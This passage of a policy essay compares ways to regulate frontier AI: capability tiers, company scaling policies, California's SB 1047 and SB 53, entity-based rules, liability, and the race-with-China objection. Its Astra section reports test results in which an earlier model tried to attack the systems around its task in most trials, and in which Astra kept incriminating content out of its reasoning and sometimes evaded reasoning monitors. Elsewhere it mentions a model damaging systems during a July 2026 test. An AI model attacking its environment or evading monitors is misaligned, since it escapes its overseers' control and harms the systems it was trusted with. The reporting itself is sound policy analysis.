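The bill only partly follows that principle. Its upper tiers depend on revenue and spending, so they match duties to what a company can afford. Those duties also match the danger only if the richest developers have the most dangerous models, which is often true but not guaranteed.

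The EU's legislators connected duties to danger more directly, writing in the preamble to the AI Act that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills, EU law and company policies. It describes a partial consensus on how to govern frontier models, with continuing disagreement about definitions and scope.

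### Safeguards that depend on test results

Scaling duties with capability still requires deciding which duties go with which abilities. Anderljung and colleagues proposed using tests to decide, and gave examples from biology. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person, but produces no new ideas, would need careful monitoring for perhaps a year. One that can help design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be released with strict safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the assistant and should consider deleting it.

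Several AI companies have adopted conditional rules. If a model passes a specified capability threshold, the company must have specified safeguards in place before going further. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. Until then, the rule adds little burden beyond testing.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI adds that company frameworks such as this served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules.

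OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

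### One threshold in practice: OpenAI's Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to a new model called Astra. A model reaches this threshold if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal

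The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It paused only the internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. This is consistent with a literal reading of the framework, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. But on that reading, a company can keep working for as long as its tests are inconclusive.

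Evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer underneath. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

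OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. The required safeguards had to address both misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the model. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, including ones written to get around its restrictions. In a test of such requests, Astra refused 91.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other software checks for abuse that the model fails to refuse, and OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

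To test for unauthorized action, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the tasks, much as its agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task partway through.

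OpenAI's handling of Astra, released on September 3, gives conditional rules some support. OpenAI had written the threshold more than a year before it announced that a model might have reached it, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But OpenAI ran the main tests and decided itself that the results were good enough. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no number for this, so an outsider cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% should pass.

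One of the safeguards also showed signs of weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework itself in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

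A company can also loosen its own rules because of competitors. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the policy now includes a table of safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, separate from what it promises to do alone. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause its work even where the policy did not require a pause, which is much weaker than the original promise. Supporters of legal duties see this as a reason to put the thresholds into law, where they would also bind a company's domestic competitors.

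### How far the duties should go

Supporters mostly agree that duties should increase from disclosure to mandatory testing, then outside audits, and finally a government power to block a model, but they disagree about how far to go.

Anthropic has changed its position on this question. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. He says this had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, and warns that requirements of little value can end up taking 95% of compliance effort. Legislatures usually cannot fix such mistakes in weeks, as a company can by revising its policy. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, hoping they would produce the evidence for better rules later.

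By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because of Mythos Preview. He now compares frontier models to airplanes, which must pass safety tests before being sold. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on June 10 that he wants the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed". He says stricter rules may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, but he would not write those rules yet.

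Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal, its *Advanced AI Framework*, alongside the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, by contrast, require both revenue and spending. The proposal also allows for a later threshold based on capabilities, since developers may learn to train dangerous models with less compute.

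Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get access to the most capable models and the unredacted report, and would publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. The proposal shares a gap with California's law, since a loss of control would count as a reportable incident only if it caused death or injury.

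The proposal is less definite than the essay is about the government's power to block models, and it gives legislators a range of options. Under the strongest, an agency could forbid a developer to release more models and, in extreme cases, make it restrict models already in use. But Anthropic also suggests limits, such as requiring the agency to go to court and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. With both limits, the government could stop a properly evaluated model only if the developer or its evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe and a judge then agreed. The bill that Anthropic was circulating in October would require the agency to go to court.

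Eight days before Anthropic published its proposal, OpenAI published one that would not let the outside evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute also warned that most of what OpenAI's plan needed to work did not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

The FRONTIER Act is in between, with regular outside assessments for the largest developers and emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks. Fathom, an organization that welcomed the bill, likes that it would license competing evaluators instead of writing one testing method into law. This partly answers Amodei's worry about rigid rules, but evaluators who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by setting conflict-of-interest rules and requiring officials to revoke the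 license of an evaluator that approved inadequate precautions. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random.

Anderljung and colleagues considered going further than any of these by requiring a government license to release a frontier model and perhaps another to develop one. They pointed out that in the United States even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to fly, and laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government. The comparison looks more apt since a model did damage during a test in July 2026.

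Even so, they thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023. They warned that premature rules could lock in bad requirements, that regulators without enough expertise could end up serving the industry, and that regulation can entrench the leading companies. That last warning applies to proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford audits more easily than a new competitor. Revenue and spending thresholds protect small competitors, but not one that has just grown large enough to threaten the leading companies.

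How far the duties should go depends partly on how much one trusts the tests. Disclosure is useful even if the tests are poor, because outsiders can see the results and criticize them. A power to block models is much riskier with poor tests, because officials could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

### Harm from weaker models

An obvious objection is that models far from the frontier also cause plenty of harm. A cheap hiring program can discriminate against thousands of applicants. Anderljung and colleagues describe a more alarming case, in which researchers used a specialized drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules. It generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly. Rules for general-purpose frontier models would not cover such a system.

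Supporters reply that a capability tier adds to other rules rather than replacing them. Anderljung and colleagues described frontier regulation as one part of a "broader policy portfolio" and deliberately left narrow systems out of their proposal. Someone who builds a system to search for poisons knows what it is for, so a law aimed at that activity can deal with it. The developer of a general-purpose model may produce the same ability without intending to. The EU has followed the portfolio approach by regulating both uses and models. Anthropic likewise pairs its duties for developers with measures such as requiring synthetic DNA sellers to check orders for dangerous sequences, which works regardless of which model the customer used, if any.

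This answers the objection as long as legislatures pass both kinds of rules. It is less convincing for abilities that first appear in frontier models and later in cheap ones. Anderljung and colleagues expected this, and suggested that once regulators know which abilities are dangerous, they could also identify training runs likely to produce them in models that are no longer state of the art. The top tier would then cover every model with a given dangerous ability, and more developers would fall into it each year as training became cheaper. Legislators would eventually have to choose between regulating all of these models and exempting small developers.

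## The case for regulating uses, companies or harms instead

Many people who want AI rules think the rules should not depend on how powerful a model is. Some would regulate how people use AI, and others would regulate the companies that develop the strongest models. A third group would rely mainly on courts to make companies pay for the damage they cause. Much of this argument came up in California in 2024, during the debate over a bill called SB 1047.

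### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February of that year. The final version applied to models that both took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. It also applied to a company that adapted such a model if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 further operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

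From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, adjusted only for inflation. The law would therefore have loosened as computing got cheaper. At 10^18 operations per dollar, $100 million buys 10^26 operations, which is the law's original compute threshold. If a dollar bought twice as many operations, a model would have to use 2 × 10^26 to reach the $100 million minimum.

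The duties began before training. A developer first had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by very well-resourced attackers
- be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled
- write and follow a safety protocol with tests for severe harm, and publish a redacted copy

The developer could not then release the model, or use it internally for anything other than training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

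California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general and, from 2026, to get an outside audit every year. Data centers would have had to check whether large customers meant to train a covered model. The state could have sought court orders against a company, or sued it if its model caused critical harm, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

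SB 1047 would have handled the accidents of 2026 better than California's current law. Under the bill, reportable incidents included those in which a model acting on its own demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody got hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would arguably have qualified.

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher with her own start-up, also opposed it, arguing that it would harm American innovation. Governor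 Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

### Newsom's veto and the case for regulating uses

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored smaller, specialized models that might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Both objections reflect his view that regulators should consider whether an AI system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

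The main argument for use-based regulation is that the same model poses different risks in different uses. A model that suggests recipes can also help a bank reject loan applications, and banking regulators already know what a fair lending decision looks like. Steven Koonin of Stanford's Hoover Institution considers rules for applications broadly feasible and notes that they are already under way, but he is much more doubtful about regulating the development of frontier models, partly because compliance is hard to verify (Koonin, 2026).

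Use-based rules also deal with harms that compute thresholds miss. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, points out that counting operations does nothing about bias or misuse. A program that wrongly denies insurance claims may need only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. Colorado's 2024 law would still apply to it, because the law covers AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about insurance, jobs, housing, loans and several other services.

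Some critics go further and say that talk of catastrophe distracts legislators from the discrimination and fraud that AI already makes easier. Those harms are a good reason to pass use-based rules, but they count against frontier rules only if the two compete for legislators' attention. They apparently did not in California in 2024, where Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the 30 days before the veto. Wiener rejected the idea that his bill dealt with remote dangers, telling KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms it covered, such as shutting down the electric grid.

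The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state would have no way to enforce limits on use once companies had built unsafe systems. Some dangers also arise before anyone uses the model. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users may be the victims, and they can do little about it.

Use-based rules can also be burdensome. In early 2025, Texas considered HB 1709, a bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. It exempted small businesses but defined a "decision" very broadly. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the ad. Using a chatbot to draft the job description might have required one too. Virginia's legislature passed a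 bill on high-risk uses, but the governor vetoed it over its effect on economic growth.

Newsom's objection to size and cost looks less fundamental because in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and applies regardless of how customers use a model. The new law dropped the vetoed bill's mandatory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. By then Newsom had also received the expert report he commissioned after the veto, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, so he may have changed his mind about thresholds. But the simplest explanation is that he cared more about how much the law required than about what triggered it.

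The legislature conceded part of his earlier point in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may also pose catastrophic risks and could need further legislation. The state must review the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for frontier AI should apply mainly to large developers rather than to models or uses. Dean Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House science office after writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and take no position on how strict the duties should be.

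Some supporters of regulating companies doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to a model's ability, and they also think that much of the danger lies in how a company behaves. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. Rules about models don't address these failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a very capable agent and the other is weak but knows how to make biological weapons.

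Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates medicines mostly product by product, because what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. But a bank whose procedures fail can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI systems are more like the bank's products, since people keep finding new ways around the safeguards and developers have to keep responding.

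A company-based law also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and extend the models they have, so a law that requires a report on each new model must specify how big a change counts. A company covered because of its spending could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous ability it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. It would also have less reason to avoid tests than under a law that applied only to models known to be dangerous, because it would be covered whatever the tests found.

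The Hugging Face attack supports this approach. OpenAI's spending would have brought the company under the rule before the test began, and nobody would have had to decide whether an unreleased research model counted.

The approach has much more trouble with a small company that has a very capable model. Suppose a firm of 50 people spends $150 million in a year and finds a training method so efficient that its model matches Mythos Preview at hacking. Its spending is far below the $1 billion threshold, so the firm has no duties. A compute threshold might also miss the model if the method is efficient enough. The European Commission could still designate the model based on its abilities.

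Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They also say it might be reasonable to add a cautiously drafted trigger covering any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities.

The opposite mistake, covering a company whose models pose little risk, does less harm. A large company that spent $2 billion on a mediocre general-purpose model would have the same duties as a leading laboratory. If compliance cost $20 million, that would be 1% of its research budget. Its next model might also be much better. A carmaker that puts someone else's chatbot in its cars would not be covered, because only spending on developing general-purpose models counts.

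The importance of the small-company case depends on how often it happens. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They are less worried that a large developer would split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and with so few companies involved, such a split would be easy to spot.

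### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it. Under a negligence standard, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they need to show only that a defective product injured them. Either way, officials do not have to decide in advance which models are dangerous, and the 50-person firm can be sued on the same terms as OpenAI.

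David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar until March 2026, is a prominent advocate of this approach. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown that September, Sacks told them to go ahead (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, and that the companies should stop asking for an approval process to replace those checks. The EU will also extend strict product liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026, though it is keeping the AI Act.

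In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout argues that lawsuits could prevent a disaster rather than just pay for it afterward. In Teachout's view, investors will not fund products likely to bring enormous legal claims, so companies will not build them. Securities law strengthens the effect by requiring companies to disclose major risks before they sell shares. Lawsuits also made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose dangers that regulators had missed.

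But this deterrent weakens when the possible harm is larger than the company. Suppose a $50 million precaution would lower the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society. A company worth $10 billion can lose only that much, so the precaution is worth only $10 million to its owners, and they have no financial reason to pay for it. Investors are in the same position because they cannot lose more than they put in. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price such a risk.

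Liability also reveals little about near misses. Amodei described the economic loss from the Hugging Face attack as minimal, so a lawsuit over it would probably recover little, however alarming the attack was. Courts are slow as well. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested in 2023 that Congress simply "let people sue you", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told him that litigation can take a decade or more. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) recalls the exchange and argues that AI needs both liability and regulation, as aviation does.

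Some people also worry that liability would be too harsh. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, Ball compares a model developer to someone who discovers a spring whose water makes people intelligent, and argues that the discoverer should not be liable for everything anyone does with that intelligence. He then describes a start-up that turns a frontier model into a sales agent and sells it to another business. If the agent defrauds a customer, a court may have to divide the blame among the model developer, the start-up and the business that bought the agent.

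In November 2026, Amodei argued that the country needs both regulation and liability, "not either alone". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines his regulatory proposals. In its passage on liability, quoted in full in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that AI companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, and considers liability vital but insufficient by itself.

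This leaves less disagreement than the argument between Sacks and Amodei suggests, since both men reject letting official approval shield a company from lawsuits. Teachout, too, would pass new safety laws on top of stronger liability. Hawley has also moved toward combining the two, and now supports mandatory federal testing. Other senators were also interested in liability in the fall of 2026, when Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models.

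### Do the leading companies write the tiers for themselves?

In 2023, Hawley said he preferred lawsuits because agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they supervise, a problem known as regulatory capture. The suspicion is stronger in AI because the leading developers have been drafting the proposals for regulation. OpenAI published its plan for federal rules in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Axios predicted that Amodei's proposals of June 2026 would lead critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

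In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and he objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Sacks made the charge more harshly, saying the companies wanted an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

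The simplest version of the capture theory, that big companies want expensive rules because small competitors cannot afford them, fits most tiered laws poorly. *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (West Hawaii Today, 2024) reported that Wiener defended SB 1047 by saying its spending thresholds would exempt most smaller start-ups. Li's start-up had raised $230 million, so a single training run large enough to meet the threshold would have used more than 40% of its money. OpenAI opposed the bill, although the theory implies it should have supported it.

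Rules can still affect the companies they exempt. SB 1047 would have made developers consider the risks from altered copies of their models, which could have discouraged them from publishing models that anyone can download. A start-up that relied on such models might have lost them even if the law didn't apply to it.

Large companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak. A company might support a federal law that requires little more than the company already does, if the law also overrides stricter state rules or blocks lawsuits. Exempting small developers doesn't prevent this. Teachout thinks weak rules are the more likely danger because new regulators are easier for an industry to control than long-established courts and state attorneys general. By that standard, Anthropic deserved criticism for its leaked draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws, but deserves credit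 for Amodei's later opposition to weakening liability.

Officials in the executive branch are also considering giving the industry a formal role through a self-regulatory organization, which would enforce its own binding rules on all frontier developers under a federal agency's supervision. Companies could appeal its decisions to the agency and then to a federal court. A defense of the idea in Lawfare acknowledges the risk of capture but argues that careful design of the organization's governance can limit it.

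### Most laws combine these approaches

Few laws follow only one of these theories. SB 1047 combined compute, training cost and liability for harm. The EU's act covers uses as well as models, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act consider company size as well as compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a mixed trigger is also worth considering, such as one for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spend at least a set amount each year.

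A law can usefully combine only so many criteria. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn dislike compute thresholds but still want clear criteria, because a test that relied on many judgments would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them. Numerical tests are easier to combine, but the choice of which comes first makes a large difference.

Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI but has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It would have no frontier duties under California's law or the FRONTIER Act, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule, which is based on spending, would cover it. That rule would not cover a start-up that spends $200 million a year and trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, though the start-up would have duties in California.

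## The case against restraint at home while rivals race

Whether a law selects developers by compute, company size or actual harm, supporters of the race objection want it to restrain the country's leading developers as little as possible. The best-known supporters are American officials worried about China, but the argument also has a European version.

### What supporters of the objection have said

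On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that countries would not win the AI future through "hand-wringing about safety". They would win it by building things such as power plants and chip factories, he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He also said too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", The Hill reported in *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025).

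Much of the case against restraint has little to do with a race. Vance also argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations, which would be reasons for light rules even if China had no AI industry.

China was much more prominent four months later, when the Senate Commerce Committee promoted a budget proposal that offered states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure. States that took the money would have had to stop enforcing many of their own AI rules for ten years. In its summary of the proposal, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, the committee wrote that the country that leads in AI "will shape the 21st century global order". It warned that America was "at serious risk of ceding its dominance" to China unless Congress acted soon. It blamed a patchwork of conflicting state laws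 and urged Americans to reject "the command-and-control policies of Europe". A single federal law would fix the patchwork, but a strict one would still slow American developers down.

David Sacks has made the argument most often. In June 2025 he called it a "fallacy" that America was so far ahead of China that it could do more or less what it wanted, CIO Dive reported. The following month he said that the consequences of losing the race were "unthinkable", according to Fortune (2025). A year later, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said "We're only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted, and an "FDA for AI" could lose America the race. The FDA is the American agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them.

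In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that beat the leading American models in blind tests of one kind of programming, at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks took this as a warning that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules" if America bogs itself down.

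Sacks supports some rules. He wants one federal rulebook instead of many state ones, and favors addressing risks "in a targeted way". He has described Claude Mythos Preview as "at the level of a cyber weapon", and says he is open to evidence of a serious problem but sees very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

In September 2026 Sacks told the laboratories that wanted a slowdown that they did not need Washington's permission. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) described this reply approvingly. But it fits awkwardly with his position, because if every month counts, a voluntary slowdown by the leading American laboratories would delay the United States as much as a compulsory one. Sacks may only have been calling their bluff. Still, the reply suggests that he objects partly to government control itself and to companies that might profit from it. In August he had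 again accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2026).

The same article's headline said that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair answer to the claim that regulation would kill the AI industry, but a weaker answer to the race objection. A foreign aircraft maker has to meet American safety standards to sell planes to American airlines, so the standards give it no advantage there, but a Chinese laboratory that builds models for the Chinese market or military does not have to meet American standards.

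Trump's own allies also disagree about what the race requires. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) described a public split in June over whether national security concerns outweigh the need to keep American companies ahead. Sacks warned against restricting access to the most advanced American models. The companies are no longer united in lobbying for speed either. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in early December.

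### The European version

European critics of strict rules worry about dependence, because Europe has no lead in frontier AI to protect. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe relies on foreign suppliers for most of its digital technology and that heavy, overlapping regulation makes it harder for European companies to catch up.

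When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, for example, governments in countries without a comparable developer had no domestic substitute. Europeans could end up with less control over AI if strict rules keep such developers from growing in Europe.

The argument is less convincing against the EU's rules for its top tier of models. These rules apply to American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU as well as to European ones, so they do not favor foreigners in the European market. A European start-up may still be worse off than an American one that can grow at home before it has to deal with the AI Act, but few start-ups train models above 10^25 FLOP. Most European complaints concern other parts of the law. For example, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) objects to excessive demands on high-risk uses of AI. Raposo thinks the changes the European Parliament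 adopted in June 2026 borrowed Draghi's language about competitiveness but were "more cosmetic than real".

### Four claims behind the argument

The race objection, in its American form, needs four claims to be true:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain lasting power.
2. Safety duties would slow that country's developers by a meaningful amount.
3. Rivals will not slow down, even if the leader does.
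4. A rival's lead would be worse than the risk that the duties would remove.

The claims about power, delay and rivals' behavior are claims of fact about the future, so nobody can check them yet. Weighing a rival's lead against the risk from AI is partly a value judgment.

Many people who favor safety duties agree that leadership in AI brings power. Chhabra (2025) is head of national security at Anthropic, which supports mandatory testing. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he told a Senate subcommittee almost exactly what the Commerce Committee had written about the global order. But he distinguishes the competition to build the best models from the competitions to get the world to use them and to put AI to work in the economy and the military. Duties on frontier developers mostly affect the building of models. A country could have the best models and still fall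 behind because its factories and armed forces were slow to adopt them.

It is harder to say whether the power would last. If China could close a gap of six to nine months, being ahead would not be worth much for long. A short lead matters far more if there is a point at which the leader pulls away for good, perhaps because its AI improves itself faster than anyone can copy it. There is less reason to fear losing a few months if one doubts that such a point exists, and anyone who believes in it has to explain why rushing to reach it would be safe.

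In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. The timing of Kimi K3 supports him. When Moonshot released it, no American law required developers to get approval before releasing a model, so approval rules cannot explain how a Chinese company had caught up. Sacks can reply that he was warning about future rules, but then his argument depends on how long those rules would delay developers. A 90-day delay would use up between a third and a half of the lead he describes, while a requirement to publish a report might use up almost none of it.

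Supporters of this argument usually take it for granted that rivals will not slow down. China plausibly would not slow down merely because America had passed a law, but that does not settle whether it would do so in exchange for American restraint that it could verify.

Suppose safety duties would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by five. The duties would then be worth having only if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as the Chinese lead. Evidence can improve both estimates, but deciding how bad it would be to live in a world order shaped by Beijing also requires judgment, and an American senator and a Brazilian farmer may reasonably disagree.

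### A two-country game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others do, can test whether the conclusion follows. Suppose two countries each choose either to race or to hold back for safety. Winning is worth 10 points, a tie 5 and losing 0. They tie if they make the same choice; otherwise, the one that races wins. Each country that races also creates a danger that lowers both countries' expected scores by *x* points, so if both race, each loses 2*x*.

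| What the countries do | Points for country A | If x = 2 | If x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A races, B holds back | 10 − x | 8 | 4 |
| A holds back, B races | −x | −2 | −6 |
| Both race | 5 − 2x | 1 | −7 |

Suppose *x* = 2. If B holds back, A gets 8 points by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and loses 2 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 point each. They would have got 5 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

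With *x* = 6, the advice reverses, and A should hold back even if B has already decided to race. If B holds back, A gets 5 points by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A loses 6 by holding back and 7 by racing.

The dividing line is 5 because racing always adds 5 points to a country's result in the contest, by turning a tie into a win or a loss into a tie, and always subtracts *x*. When *x* is below 5, the race objection is sound advice to a country acting alone, although both countries would still do better with an agreement to hold back as long as *x* is above zero. When *x* is above 5, the objection fails even if the rival never holds back.

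So a disagreement that seems to be about China can be about the size of the danger. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance's speech reflected a belief, then common among Trump officials, that people dramatically overstated what AI could do. That belief amounts to a low *x*. Someone who holds the same opinion of China but thinks the danger is much greater should reach the opposite conclusion.

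The two governments may not agree on the danger either. If A thinks *x* is 6 and B thinks it is 2, A will hold back and B will race. A made the right choice by its own estimate, but it still loses 6 points. A would therefore have good reason to try to convince B that the danger is real.

The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. Sacks's word "unthinkable" suggests something much worse than zero, so suppose that losing scores −10 points and *x* is still 6. If B holds back, A still does better by holding back, by 5 points to 4. But if B races, A now scores −16 by holding back and −7 by racing, so it should race too. Each country would hold back if it could be sure the other would, and race otherwise. A reliable way to check on the rival would then be more useful than any argument about the danger.

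### How much safety would a racing team give up?

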